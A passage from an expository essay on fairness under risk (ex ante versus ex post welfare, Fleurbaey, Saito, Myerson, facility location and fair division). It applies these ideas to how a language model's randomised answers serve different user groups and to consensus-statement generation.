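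Ex ante maximin violates this principle, as does any other rule that applies inequality aversion to expected utilities. The 2009 working-paper version gives an example about climate change. In one scenario the high latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Either way, the distribution of well-being is much worse than it would have been without climate change. But if each person's possible gains balance their possible losses, nobody's expected utility falls. An ex ante egalitarian must then judge climate change harmless, even though they would consider either outcome a disaster.

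Fleurbaey's 2006 draft also argues directly that "opposed" is no better than "fixed". Suppose a device already contains the winner's name, and everyone can read it. If the name is Ann's, the situation is the same as giving her the good outright, and an impartial observer would regard the result as equally good if the name were Bob's. Covering the name should therefore not make the situation any better or worse. A coin is such a device because its starting conditions determine how it will land.

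This argument won't satisfy anyone who sides with Diamond, because it doesn't say how the name got into the device. Bob has had his chance if a fair draw put it there, but not if an official chose a relative. Fleurbaey recognises the problem and stipulates that an earlier coin toss selected Ann in the "fixed" prospect. The two prospects are then plausibly equal, but Diamond was objecting to a prospect with no such toss. The later paper avoids the issue by assuming that the utilities already include whatever matters about the fairness of the draw.

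### The equally distributed equivalent

Statewise dominance compares policies only when one is better in every outcome. To rank the rest, Fleurbaey uses the equally distributed equivalent of an outcome. This is the utility level that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. A common formula for two people is

e(u_1, u_2) = φ⁻¹(½ φ(u_1) + ½ φ(u_2)),

where φ is an increasing function that flattens out as utility rises. If φ is the square root, e(1, 0) = (½ × 1 + ½ × 0)² = 0.25. An observer with this degree of aversion to inequality would accept 0.25 for each person in place of 1 for one and 0 for the other.

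The criterion is the expected value of e. With the square root, an even lottery over the verdict a = (1, 0) and the balanced answer b = (0, 1) scores 0.25, while the compromise c = (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.4.

The inverse function φ⁻¹ matters when everyone shares the same risk. If an observer omits it and just averages the square roots of the utilities, a certain 0.4 for both people scores 0.63 and the "together" prospect scores 0.5. The observer then rejects a gamble that both people prefer, for the sake of equality, although the gamble cannot produce inequality. With the inverse, the scores are 0.4 and 0.5, so the observer prefers the gamble, as both people do.

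Fleurbaey proves that a continuous ranking must take this form if it satisfies three conditions:

- It respects statewise dominance.
- When there is no risk, it is better for everyone to be better off.
- When everyone fares alike in every outcome, it is better for everyone to expect more.

The proof replaces each possible outcome with its equally distributed equivalent, which by dominance leaves the policy's value unchanged. Everyone then faces the same risk, so the third condition ranks policies by the expected value of these equivalents.

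For an observer who gives absolute priority to the worst-off, (1, 0) is no better than 0 for everyone, so the equivalent of an outcome is its minimum. The criterion becomes

E[min over g of r_g],

which is ex post maximin. The 2006 draft reaches this result by adding Hammond equity, a condition named after the economist Peter Hammond. It permits any change that raises the worse-off of two people and lowers the better-off without reversing their order, however small the gain and large the loss.

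One family of these criteria, with a weaker aversion to inequality, gives the worst-off position in each outcome the largest weight, the next position a smaller one, and so on. With weights of two thirds and one third, the lottery over a and b scores 0.33, still below the compromise. These criteria respect everyone's expected utility as long as the order from worst-off to best-off is the same in every outcome. The lottery over a and b does not meet this condition, because the groups change places between the two outcomes.

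### When everyone expects more and someone always gets less

Both groups expect 0.5 from the even lottery and 0.4 from the compromise, so the lottery is better by the ex ante Pareto principle. But one group gets 0 whichever answer the model draws, so the compromise always has the higher minimum. An observer who ranks single answers by their minimum and accepts statewise dominance must choose the compromise.

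Anyone who would choose c over either a or b when each is given with certainty faces the same conflict. It does not arise for an observer who adds up rewards, because the rewards total 1 for a and for b but only 0.8 for c.

The ex ante Pareto principle and statewise dominance conflict for any impartial observer with even a slight aversion to inequality. Take any unequal outcome (x, y), and let m be the average of x and y. The observer would give up a little of the total for equality, and so ranks (m − ε, m − ε) above (x, y) for some small ε. Being impartial, the observer also ranks it above (y, x). In an even lottery over (x, y) and (y, x), each person expects m, so the lottery is better than (m − ε, m − ε) by the ex ante Pareto principle, but worse by statewise dominance, because both of its possible outcomes are worse.

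An impartial observer who accepts both principles therefore cannot be averse to inequality in utilities. Fleurbaey proves a version of this result, and Mongin and Pivato report several others. The observer may still favour spreading money evenly, if an extra dollar adds more to the utility of the poor than to that of the rich. Without impartiality, the principles imply only a weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

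### Why overrule what everyone would choose?

A simple defence of the ex ante Pareto principle is that if everyone would take a gamble for their own sake, an observer who forbids it seems to be imposing a preference for equality on people who all expect to be worse off without the gamble.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, answer this defence with a case about two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8. The other would give one child perfect sight, worth 1, and leave the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, with each child equally likely to be the one who does badly. The risky medicine therefore has an expected value of 0.825 for each child. Teresa cares about equality, and if she knew which child would do badly,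 she would choose 0.8 for both.

Teresa could tell each child's guardian that the risky medicine was the best bet for that child. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that this justification relies on the guardians' ignorance. If Teresa knew that Bill would do badly, she could not justify the risky medicine to him by saying that his guardian, who did not know, had favoured it. If she could find out without giving anything up, she ought to. She cannot find out, but she knows that one child's guardian would object if fully informed, and that she would side with that guardian whichever child it was. She should therefore choose the medicine that gives both children 0.8.

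This is a strong reply to the claim that the lottery is good for everyone, because that claim is false given full information. It is a weaker reply to the claim that people may take risks with their own prospects. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that Adam and Bill have no right to Teresa's medicine, so refusing them the gamble would not violate their autonomy even if they were adults who preferred it. They accept that she would have good reason to choose the gamble if both had engaged her to act in their expected interest.

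Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve discuss a real case from 2009, when the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties. It judged that the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. But screening would have greatly helped some women whose undiagnosed cancer would otherwise have left them among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve regard the Task Force as partly an agent of each woman and partly a public body responsible for a fair distribution of health. The developer of a language model is in a similar position, since the model works for each user separately but one policy determines how all groups fare.

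The argument also depends on what counts as part of an outcome. If it matters that the child with poor sight had a fair chance of perfect sight, then 0.65 after a fair draw is less bad than 0.65 without one. Teresa must then weigh that difference against the lower minimum, and full information alone does not determine which medicine she should choose.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* objects that the principle's definition is incomplete, because what a person can expect depends on how that person is described. If the groups are described as "group 1" and "group 2", each expects 0.5 from the lottery over a and b. If they are described as "the group that the draw will favour" and "the group that it will not", the first expects 1 and the second expects 0. The paper defends a reading on which the principle favours a policy only if it is better for everyone under every such description.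 The principle then does not favour the lottery over the compromise, because the group that the draw will not favour does better with the compromise.

### A risk that one group takes alone

Ex post maximin goes further than the full-information argument can justify. Suppose every available response is worth 0.4 to group 2, while group 1 can have either 0.4 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 0. The gamble gives group 1 an expected 0.5 and does not affect group 2. Ex post maximin still rejects it, because the gamble scores ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0 = 0.2 and the certain response scores 0.4. An adviser who knew the outcome would recommend the gamble if group 1 was going to win and the certain response if it was going to lose, so statewise dominance does not decide between them.

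The verdict also depends on how well off group 2 is. If group 2 always had 1, the gamble would score 0.5 and ex post maximin would accept it.

Fleurbaey shows that every criterion averse to inequality has this problem. A ranking must be a weighted sum of utilities if it satisfies statewise dominance and respects the expected utilities of any subgroup whose members all face the same risk while everyone else faces none. The subgroup condition is much weaker than the full ex ante Pareto principle. The problem is awkward in practice because past generations face no risk, so how well they lived could determine which risks their descendants may take.

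Fleurbaey calls this a serious challenge and replies that such comparisons are less odd than they look. The criteria that weight people by their position let a generation take any risk if it will be better off than its ancestors in every outcome. They restrict risks only if bad luck could leave the generation worse off than its ancestors, which resembles familiar principles of sustainability. This reply is persuasive if the concern is inequality itself, but less so if the concern is for people who do badly, because a reward of 0 is equally bad for group 1 whether group 2 gets 0.4 or 1.

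### When to assess welfare

Judging realised outcomes does not require favouring equality. In *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*, Mongin (2019) recalls that Hammond's papers of 1981 to 1983 sharpened the conflict between the ex ante and ex post approaches, and that Hammond preferred the ex post one but gave a utilitarian solution. In Hammond's version, society applies the Pareto principle only to what people prefer in each outcome, and uses its own probabilities and attitude to risk. Hammond says in the interview that society could adopt people's attitudes to risk if it judged them ethically appropriate.

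Hammond's case rests on consequentialism, the principle that Machina's mother rejects when she refuses a second toss. Hammond objects that without this principle, anyone making a decision would have to consider what came before it, including how every past uncertainty was resolved. The objection has some force for chatbots, which often lack a record of earlier draws, but it shows only that the mother's rule is hard to follow.

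*Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) examined rules that select a distribution of utilities from a feasible set. Suppose a developer faces two equally common kinds of prompt. The feasible rewards lie on or below the line from (2, 0) to (0, 1) for one kind, and on or below the line from (1, 0) to (0, 2) for the other. An egalitarian rule selects the highest equal rewards.

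- If the developer applies the egalitarian rule to each kind of prompt separately, both groups get 2/3 every time.
- If the developer applies it to average rewards over both kinds, the best plan is (2, 0) for one kind and (0, 2) for the other. Each group then averages 1.

A rule that maximises the sum selects (2, 0) and (0, 2) either way. The reason is Myerson's first theorem, which states that a rule that is Pareto optimal and linear must be utilitarian. A rule is linear if applying it before or after the uncertainty is resolved gives the same expected utilities. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) add that, for two people, the rules that meet these conditions are the utilitarian ones that break ties in a certain egalitarian way.

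Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with concavity, which requires that nobody expects to lose if society applies the rule early. Together with Pareto optimality and a condition that removing unchosen options does not affect the choice, concavity leaves only utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Timing matters only for the egalitarian rules. In the example, waiting reduces each group's expected reward by a third, which violates the ex ante Pareto principle, but on each prompt, deciding early leaves one group with nothing. The example involves no random draw, so a developer who averages over prompts takes a side in this dispute even if the model always gives the same answers.

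### When groups disagree about the probabilities

All these arguments depend on everyone using the same probabilities. Suppose instead that the compromise is worth 0.55 to each group and that each group believes the model gives its favourite answer 60 per cent of the time. Both expect 0.6 from the lottery and prefer it to the compromise. But the probabilities of a and b add up to 1, so at least one group is wrong. If the true odds are even, each group's expected value is only 0.5, and the compromise is better under the sum and under both forms of maximin.

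Mongin and Pivato discuss such cases as "spurious unanimity", agreement that exists only because people's disagreements cancel out. In their example, there are two possible states, and each of two people assigns a probability of 0.6 to a different one. Each would gain 20 in the state they think likelier and lose 10 in the other. Both expect a gain of 8, but they disagree about which state is likelier and which they want to occur. Respecting their shared preference would mean deferring to them on a question of fact.

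When people agree on the probabilities, a utilitarian can accept both the ex ante and the ex post approach. When people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, Harsanyi's premises conflict, and even a utilitarian must choose between the two approaches. The model's own probabilities provide common probabilities for which answer is drawn, but not for what happens after the answer is given. For example, one group may expect a medical treatment to work while another does not.

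Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only to prospects that depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. Society's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show that this proposal can still go wrong when people have private information. Suppose two people each assign probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 to three states. One then learns that the third state is false, and the other that the first is false. Each now assigns 0.04 to the second state and 0.96 to the other state they still consider possible.

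A bet that pays 100 unless the second state is true is worth 96 to each of them. They agree on the chance of every payoff, so the restricted principle recommends the bet. But their combined information shows that the second state is true and the bet will pay nothing. Averaging their probabilities gives that state only 0.04. In the interview, Hammond mentions using a weighted geometric mean instead, which gives the same answer whether probabilities are combined before or after new evidence arrives. In this example, it assigns zero to any state that either person has ruled out, which leaves only the second state, the true one.

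### What counts as an outcome

Hild, Jeffrey and Risse object that an outcome under one description is an uncertain prospect under a finer one. An ex post observer who keeps refining the description may switch back and forth on which of two options is better.

Group rewards are open to this objection because they summarise many people. Suppose the compromise gives each group 0.4 because it fully satisfies 40 per cent of the members and does nothing for the rest. Every response then gives some individuals 0, so ex post maximin over individuals ranks a, b and c equally. A coarser description of the outcomes can favour the lottery instead. If the software draws anew for each request, each group's average reward over a year will be close to 0.5, and the lottery will almost certainly give both groups more than the compromise does.

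## Criteria that count both chances and outcomes

Neither form of maximin ranks the three prospects for Ann and Bob in the order that Fleurbaey found intuitive, with "together" best, "opposed" in the middle and "fixed" worst. A weighted average of the two forms does:

V = δ · min over g of E[r_g] + (1 − δ) · E[min over g of r_g].

The weight δ, between 0 and 1, is how much fair chances count relative to fair outcomes. "Together" scores 0.5, "opposed" scores 0.5δ and "fixed" scores 0, so every δ strictly between 0 and 1 gives the intuitive order. The criterion generalizes to any welfare function W as δ · W(E[r]) + (1 − δ) · E[W(r)].

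### The weighted average

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler's *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997) proposes a rule of this kind based on the Gini index, the standard measure of income inequality. The rule averages the Gini index of people's expected incomes with the expected Gini index of their actual incomes. For two people, the corresponding welfare function puts three quarters of the weight on the lower income and one quarter on the higher.

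Ben-Porath and colleagues place this rule in a family they call min-of-means, whose members take the lowest of several weighted averages. The weighted form of maximin also belongs to this family, as can be seen from the zero-sum game behind ex ante maximin. The imaginary opponent must name a group before the draw for a share δ of the developer's score, but can wait and name whichever group did worst for the rest.

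In the siblings example, the even lottery over the verdict a = (1, 0) and the balanced answer b = (0, 1) scores 0.5δ, and the compromise c = (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.4, so the lottery scores higher only if δ exceeds 0.8. Replacing the minimum with the Gini weights raises the lottery's ex post value from 0 to 0.25 and lowers the threshold to 0.6.

We can also use this comparison to measure δ. If a judge finds the coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly as good as a compromise worth x to each group, then δ = 2x. For example, a judge who finds the toss exactly as good as 0.25 for each group has δ = 0.5.

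The best policy is all or nothing here. If the model gives the compromise with probability 1 − q and tosses the coin otherwise, the score is 0.4 + q(0.5δ − 0.4), so the best q is 0 when δ is below 0.8 and 1 when it is above. KL regularisation smooths the switch. By the same steps as before, the optimal policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp([δ Σ_g λ*_g r_g(y) + (1 − δ) min over g of r_g(y)] / β).

With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the compromise has a probability of 0.96 at δ = 0, 0.69 at δ = 0.5, one third at δ = 0.8 and 0.16 at δ = 1.

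### Which axioms support it

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, derived the weighted average from axioms. He mainly studies a person with a stake in the result. In his example, X finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl and can keep it or toss a coin for it with his brother Y. X values his own payoff but loses α for each unit by which he is behind Y and β for each unit by which he is ahead. When α exceeds β, X tosses a fair coin if δ, the weight on the ex ante term, is at least (1 + α − β)/(α + β), and otherwise keeps the ticket. For α = 1 and β = 0.6, values that economists often assume, the threshold is 0.875.

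Saito also proves a more general result that covers the minimum. Suppose a judge ranks single responses by their lowest group reward. The judge must rank policies by the weighted average, for some δ, if the ranking meets three conditions:

- It is complete, transitive and continuous, and higher rewards are better when all groups get the same.
- Mixing two policies in the same proportion with a response that is worth the same to every group does not change which is better.
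- A policy that is at least as good as another both ex ante and ex post is at least as good overall.

The third condition means that only a policy's ex ante and ex post values matter, so one can plot each policy as a point with those two values as its coordinates. The second condition means that the two values trade off at a constant rate. Equally good policies therefore lie on the same straight line, and all such lines are parallel, with a slope that gives δ.

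The second condition is a weak form of the independence axiom. Full independence would also cover mixing with an unequal response such as a, which can offset one group's poor chances or add to the other's good ones. Any judge with δ above 0 violates full independence.

Because of this violation, a new option can make an old one more likely. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the model can give only a or c. It should always give c, since group 2 gets nothing from a. If b becomes available, the model should give option a half the time. *Stochastic Expected Inequity-Averse Choice* (2021) finds violations of this kind in the choices that Saito's model implies. They make sense here because b compensates group 2 for the times when the model gives a, though they may look irrational in a single shopper.

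Saito's conditions still allow δ to be 0 or 1. Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, exclude both extremes with a stricter dominance condition. If one policy is at least as good as another for every person's prospects and for the distribution in every outcome, and strictly better on any of these counts, then it must be strictly better overall. Two comparisons, using the Gini weights, show how this works:

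- A certain 0.5 for both groups gives them the same expected rewards as the coin toss between a and b, but a better distribution however the coin lands. A pure ex ante judge is indifferent between the two.
- A certain 0.25 for both groups is as good as either a or b in its realised distribution, but the coin toss gives each group an expected 0.5. A pure ex post judge is indifferent between these.

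The stricter condition requires a preference in both cases. Gajdos and Maurin prove that this condition, together with some technical conditions, places every policy's value strictly between its ex ante and ex post values whenever the two differ. The minimum does not meet the condition, because raising the better-off group's reward leaves the minimum unchanged. A welfare function that gives the better-off group even a little weight can meet it.

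The basic conditions allow the weight to vary from policy to policy. Two more conditions make it constant in cases like this one, where the ex ante value is never below the ex post value. A final condition treats gains in ex ante and ex post welfare symmetrically and sets δ at one half. With this value, the compromise easily beats the lottery in the siblings example. But anyone who doubts that chances and outcomes matter equally will also doubt the symmetry condition, so it does little to settle the value of δ.

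A single δ may also be too simple. According to *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2023), Takanashi has axiomatised preferences in which the weight on ex ante fairness differs between recipients, which Saito's model does not allow. A developer might want different weights if a bad draw would give one group an irritating answer and another a dangerous one.

For every δ strictly between 0 and 1, the weighted average violates both the ex ante Pareto principle and statewise dominance, whereas neither form of maximin violates both. At δ = 0.5, the coin toss ties with a compromise worth 0.25 to each group. If the compromise is worth 0.3, the rule selects it although both groups expect 0.5 from the toss. If it is worth 0.2, the rule selects the toss although the compromise has a higher minimum however the coin lands. An impartial judge who is averse to inequality has to give up at least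 one of these principles. A judge who uses the weighted average gives up both and keeps only the weaker requirement that a policy better both ex ante and ex post is better overall.

### Fair chances above a floor

A developer can also treat the two concerns differently, as a limit and a goal. The rule is to discard every response that gives some group less than a floor f, and then to apply ex ante maximin to the rest:

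maximise over π: min over g of E[r_g]
subject to π(y) = 0 whenever min over g of r_g(y) < f.

This is the earlier linear programme with a shorter list of responses. We can see the effect by adding two milder answers to the siblings example: a softened verdict, a′ = (0.7, 0.2), and a balanced account that leans slightly to one side, b′ = (0.2, 0.7).

| Floor | Responses allowed | Best policy | Lowest expected reward | Lowest possible reward |
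|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all five | a or b, even chances | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | a′, b′, c | a′ or b′, even chances | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | c | always c | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each increase of 0.2 in the floor lowers each group's expected reward by 0.05. In this example, that seems a small loss in exchange for the guarantee.

With these values, the weighted average never ranks the middle policy above both extremes. At δ = 0.8 all three policies score 0.4, and at any other δ one of the extremes is strictly better. If the softened answers were worth 0.75 instead of 0.7 to the group they favour, the weighted average would select them for δ between about 0.73 and 0.89. If they were worth 0.65, it would not select them at any δ, but a floor of 0.2 still would.

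The two rules also differ in how they treat rare bad answers. Suppose one policy gives c half the time and a and b a quarter of the time each. Its ex ante value is 0.45 and its ex post value is 0.2, the same as for the even lottery over a′ and b′, so the weighted average ranks the two policies equally at every δ. But the first policy leaves one group with nothing in half of its draws, while the second never gives anyone less than 0.2. A developer who is worried about very bad answers, rather than inequality in general, needs the floor.

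The floor has the opposite weakness, an abrupt cutoff. A response worth 0.199 to one group and 1 to the other fails a floor of 0.2, while one worth 0.2 to both passes. Small errors in the learned rewards can therefore change which responses are allowed. The floor also depends on the zero point of each group's scale, which comparison data do not determine.

### Who sets the floor

If each group in this example cared only about its own expected reward, the groups would unanimously reject a floor. A floor therefore needs a justification other than expected reward. Bad answers may do harm that the reward doesn't measure, or the groups may dislike risk more than the learned rewards reflect.

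Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of risk, that each group values a response with reward r at √r. The lottery over a and b is then worth 0.5 to each group, the lottery over a′ and b′ about 0.64, and the compromise about 0.63. Both groups would choose the lottery over a′ and b′, which a developer working from the learned rewards would find only with a floor. So it is reasonable to ask members of each group for the worst answer they would accept, instead of leaving the choice to the developer's engineers. However, members may exaggerate, and a group that insists on a high floor can remove the other group's favourite answers from the list.

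A floor can also be too high for any response to meet. A floor of 0.5 rules out all five responses, because none gives both groups that much. The highest floor that some response meets is the largest of the responses' lowest group rewards, here 0.4. Lowering the floor to that level always restores a solution, the same one as under ex post maximin. The developer could instead let the model decline to answer, but this helps only if declining gives both groups at least the floor.

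A natural way to set the floor is to take an answer that the model can always give, such as a refusal to judge the quarrel, and require that no group ever does worse than it would with that answer. The model can then always meet the floor, because that answer meets it. The guarantee may be weak, since a refusal is often worth little to anyone.

When some response meets the floor but the training method cannot exclude every bad response, the developer can require only that responses meet it with high probability. The earlier policy from ex post maximin with a penalty weight of 0.1 gave the compromise in about 96.5 per cent of draws, so it met a floor of 0.4 that often. This relaxation does not help if no response meets the floor, because the probability of meeting it is then zero.

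### How far apart the two standards can be

In the siblings example, the developer knows the rewards. When people report their own wishes, a rule must also give them no reason to lie, and this constraint affects the two standards differently. Barak and Talgam-Cohen measure the effect in facility location, where losses are distances. They divide a rule's loss by the lowest loss possible if everyone's true location were known, and take the worst case.

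Suppose a facility is to be placed on a line where two people live at −1 and 1. The midpoint is a distance of 1 from both, but the person at 1 could claim to live at 3 and move the facility to 1. Choosing between the outermost reported locations by coin toss, as described earlier, removes the incentive to lie. Each person's expected distance is still 1, so the ratio to the optimum is 1 ex ante, but one person always ends up 2 away, so the ratio is 2 ex post.

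Procaccia and Tennenholtz devised the best truthful rule for the ex post standard. It builds at the midpoint half the time and at each outermost location a quarter of the time. If the person at 1 exaggerates by one unit, the midpoint comes half a unit closer with probability one half, and the outermost location moves a unit further away with probability one quarter, so the expected gain and loss cancel. The expected largest distance is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5, which gives a ratio of 1.5.

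The same rule gives each of the two an expected cost of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 2 = 1, the same as the coin toss. Anyone living between them has a lower expected cost. On a line, the rule therefore attains the best ratio by both standards, and a planner who picks the coin toss gives up ex post fairness without improving the ex ante ratio.

In two dimensions a gap remains between the best ex ante and ex post ratios, but its exact size is unknown. Barak and Talgam-Cohen's best ex ante rule turns the map by a random angle, draws the smallest upright box around the reported locations, and builds at one of its corners at random. Its ratio is at most 1.598. They prove that no truthful rule can do better than about 1.605 ex post. In high dimensions the advantage of randomising disappears by both standards, because the ratios approach 2, which a planner can achieve by always building at one fixed person's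 location.

The proof starts with a crowd at one point and spreads it evenly over the corners of a regular figure around that point, using dimensions not yet used. Truthfulness implies that this move cannot bring the facility closer, on average, to the original point, since people there could otherwise have gained by claiming to live at the corners. Some corner must then be further from the facility than the original point was, and the proof repeats the step with the crowd at that corner. After k steps, somebody's expected distance from the facility is close to √k, although everyone lives within about √k/2 of a single central point.

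The ratio comes close to this limit only with very many dimensions and people. With 100 dimensions, the formula in the proof gives a ratio of only about 1.3, and the construction needs 11^10 people, or about 26 billion. With two people, a coin toss between their locations has an ex ante ratio of 1 in any number of dimensions. People's wishes about a language model's answers also vary in many dimensions, including length, tone and difficulty, so the result is a reason not to expect much from randomisation when very many groups with very different wishes may misreport them, but little follows from it about two or three groups.

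### Exact before the draw, approximate after it

When a planner has many things to give out, fair chances and fair outcomes conflict less, because good luck on one item can offset bad luck on another. Economists and computer scientists call the search for rules that satisfy both standards "best of both worlds". They usually measure fairness by envy. An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own, and envy-free up to one good (EF1) if any envy of another person's bundle would end after removing a single good from that bundle.

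As Chen and Long report, Aziz and colleagues proved that when a bundle's value to each person is the sum of the values of its goods, some lottery is always exactly envy-free in expectation and EF1 in every outcome. Babaioff and colleagues guaranteed each person a proportional share in expectation, along with a guarantee on the share they actually receive. For more general valuations, Feldman and colleagues kept EF1 in every outcome but had to weaken the ex ante guarantee to half of envy-freeness.

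EF1 is easy to satisfy when there is only one good. If Ann wins the kidney, removing it from her bundle leaves Bob nothing to envy, so both tossing a coin for the kidney and giving it to Ann outright satisfy EF1. With many goods, EF1 rules out extreme results, such as one person getting everything on a coin toss.

Over a long series of prompts that matter equally to both groups, a model can likewise improve the outcomes without changing the chances by correlating its draws. If it tosses a separate coin for each of 100 sibling quarrels, each group has even chances every time, but the numbers of verdicts and balanced answers will differ by about 8 on average. If it tosses a coin only for the first quarrel and then alternates, the chances for each quarrel are still even, and the two numbers never differ by more than one.

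Alternation works because the prompts are equally important. When goods of any value arrive one at a time and must be allocated immediately, no rule can guarantee even approximate fairness in every outcome, so Chen and Long ask how likely a fair outcome can be. For EF1 with n people, the probability is at most (n + 1)/(2n), which is 75 per cent for two people and close to 50 per cent for a large number. This limit holds even for arbitrarily weak approximations of EF1. Under a stricter standard, which requires that removing any one good would end the envy, the probability can be arbitrarily low.

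Chen and Long get a better result for a third standard, which requires each person to reach their proportional share after adding one good that somebody else received. If the planner picks a recipient for each good independently and uniformly, the expected fraction of this standard that everyone reaches falls towards zero as the number of people grows. Under Chen and Long's rule, everyone reaches about 38 per cent of the standard with probability close to 1 in large groups. The rule puts goods that a person values similarly into batches and gives that person exactly one good from each completed batch that passes them. Like independent draws, it is exactly envy-free in expectation.

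### When the goods are the lottery

An allocation can be fair in expectation yet almost certain to turn out unfair, even if the planner never randomizes. In *Fair Division of Lotteries*, Igarashi and Oh (2026) give the example of two fishers dividing three fishing grounds. Tina wants only tuna, and Sam wants only salmon. Two of the grounds yield 5 tons of each fish. The third is unexplored, and for each kind of fish separately, it holds 1,000 tons with probability 0.01 and otherwise none.

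If Tina takes the two known grounds and Sam the unexplored one, each expects 10 tons and neither envies the other. Afterwards, Sam is free of envy only if his ground has salmon, and Tina only if it has no tuna, so the allocation is envy-free with probability 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If each takes a known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one, Tina envies him beforehand because she expects 15 tons from his share and only 5 from her own. But the allocation is envy-free afterwards with probability 0.99.

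The goods themselves are random here, whereas a language model's policy randomises over responses. The closest parallel for a language model is an answer whose value depends on later events, such as advice to try a treatment that rarely works. A planner who hands out uncertain goods can only choose who bears which risk and cannot change the probabilities of the draw or correlate it with other draws, as a planner who controls the draw can.

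The example also depends on an extreme jackpot. If the catches follow Poisson distributions, the usual model for counts of random events, Igarashi and Oh prove that any allocation that is envy-free in expectation also has the highest possible chance of being envy-free once the catches are known. They extend this to other cases where each good's value has the same distribution for everyone and is the sum of some number of copies of one basic random amount, with the number varying by good. With three or more people, the extension needs a further condition on that amount. Expected rewards are therefore a poor guide mainly when much of a group's expectation comes from rare, very good results.

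### A lottery over consensus statements

To write consensus statements, Blair and Larson represent each person by a model that has read that person's opinion. A statement's utility for the person is the probability that this model would write it. For lotteries over statements they use the ex ante core, a standard from the theory of coalitions. A distribution p is in the core if no coalition S of the n people can find another distribution p′ such that

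(|S| / n) · E_p′[u_i] ≥ E_p[u_i] for every member i of S,

with a strict inequality for at least one member. A coalition with 30 per cent of the people controls 30 per cent of the probability, and it can object if it could do better with that share alone, even if the rest of the probability went to statements worth nothing to it.

Suppose group 1 contains 60 per cent of the users in the siblings example. It could assign its 60 per cent share of the probability to the verdict a, which would secure 0.6 for its members. Always giving the compromise provides only 0.4, so group 1 would object. With the original three responses, the only policy in the core gives a 60 per cent of the time and b 40 per cent. The core depends on the groups' sizes, unlike ex ante maximin, and on how much they like each response, unlike a maximal lottery. For example, if the compromise were worth 0.9 to both groups,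 always giving it would be in the core.

To find a policy in the core, Blair and Larson maximise Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected utilities. The reason this works is short. If p maximises the product, moving towards any other distribution p′ cannot raise the sum of the logarithms of expected utility, which implies

Σ_i E_p′[u_i] / E_p[u_i] ≤ n.

If a coalition S could object, each of its members would have a ratio of at least n/|S|, and one member would have more. The ratios within S alone would then add up to more than n, which is impossible.

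The algorithm then turns this lottery over whole statements into a rule for choosing each token, the small piece of text that a model writes at each step. Each token's probability is its share of the total probability of the statements that begin with the text so far. Choosing tokens this way until the statement is complete produces each statement with exactly the probability it had in the lottery.

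Blair and Larson tested this on simulated people with random preferences over 81 statements, formed by three choices at each of four steps. For each policy, they searched for the largest factor by which a coalition could improve every member's utility. A factor above 1 means that the coalition can object. The factor for the Nash policy stayed at 1 however polarised the preferences were, as the proof implies. As polarisation rose, choosing uniformly among the statements became steadily easier to object to, and always giving the statement with the highest total utility became much easier to object to. The test confirms that both alternatives fail, but it used no real opinions or text.

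The choice of utility matters more than the test shows, because two scales that rank single statements identically for each person can rank a lottery and a compromise differently. Suppose one statement has a probability of 10^−20 under the first person's model and 10^−40 under the second's, another has the reverse, and a compromise has 10^−25 under both. A coin toss between the first two gives each person an expected probability 50,000 times that of the compromise, so the toss is better on that scale. On a logarithmic scale, which Blair and Larson use to evaluate single statements, the toss averages −30 and the compromise scores −25, so the compromise is better.

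### A search for one statement

When a use requires a single text, as many do, Blair and Larson look for the statement that serves the least satisfied person best, using two search methods. Beam search builds several partial statements at once and keeps the few with the highest minimum score. Finite lookahead tries short continuations, picks the best, adds its first token and repeats. They compare these methods with picking the best of several complete drafts, and with the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements, collects critiques and holds a simulated vote.

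The measure was the statement's perplexity for the person it suits worst. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability, so lower figures are better. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and three issues, with opinions from the Habermas Machine's dataset. In further experiments, Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements, and Gemma, Llama and GPT-4.1 each scored them. GPT-4.1 did this by ranking six statements on behalf of each person, and the last column gives the average of the worst rank assigned for any person.

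| Method | Llama writes and scores | Gemma writes and scores | Gemma writes, Llama scores | Worst rank by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 4 drafts | 6.35 | – | – | – |
| Best of 5 drafts | – | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Best of 50 drafts | – | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Habermas Machine, prompted | 9.67 | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

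In the main experiment, beam search more than halved the worst-off person's perplexity compared with the best of four drafts, but the same model guided the search and scored the results. When Llama scored Gemma's statements, even the best of five drafts beat both search methods. GPT-4.1 ranked beam search slightly ahead of the best of five, but the best of 50 led on all three measures in the further experiments. This suggests that some of the gain in the first column comes from fitting the scoring model's tendencies rather than the person's opinion.

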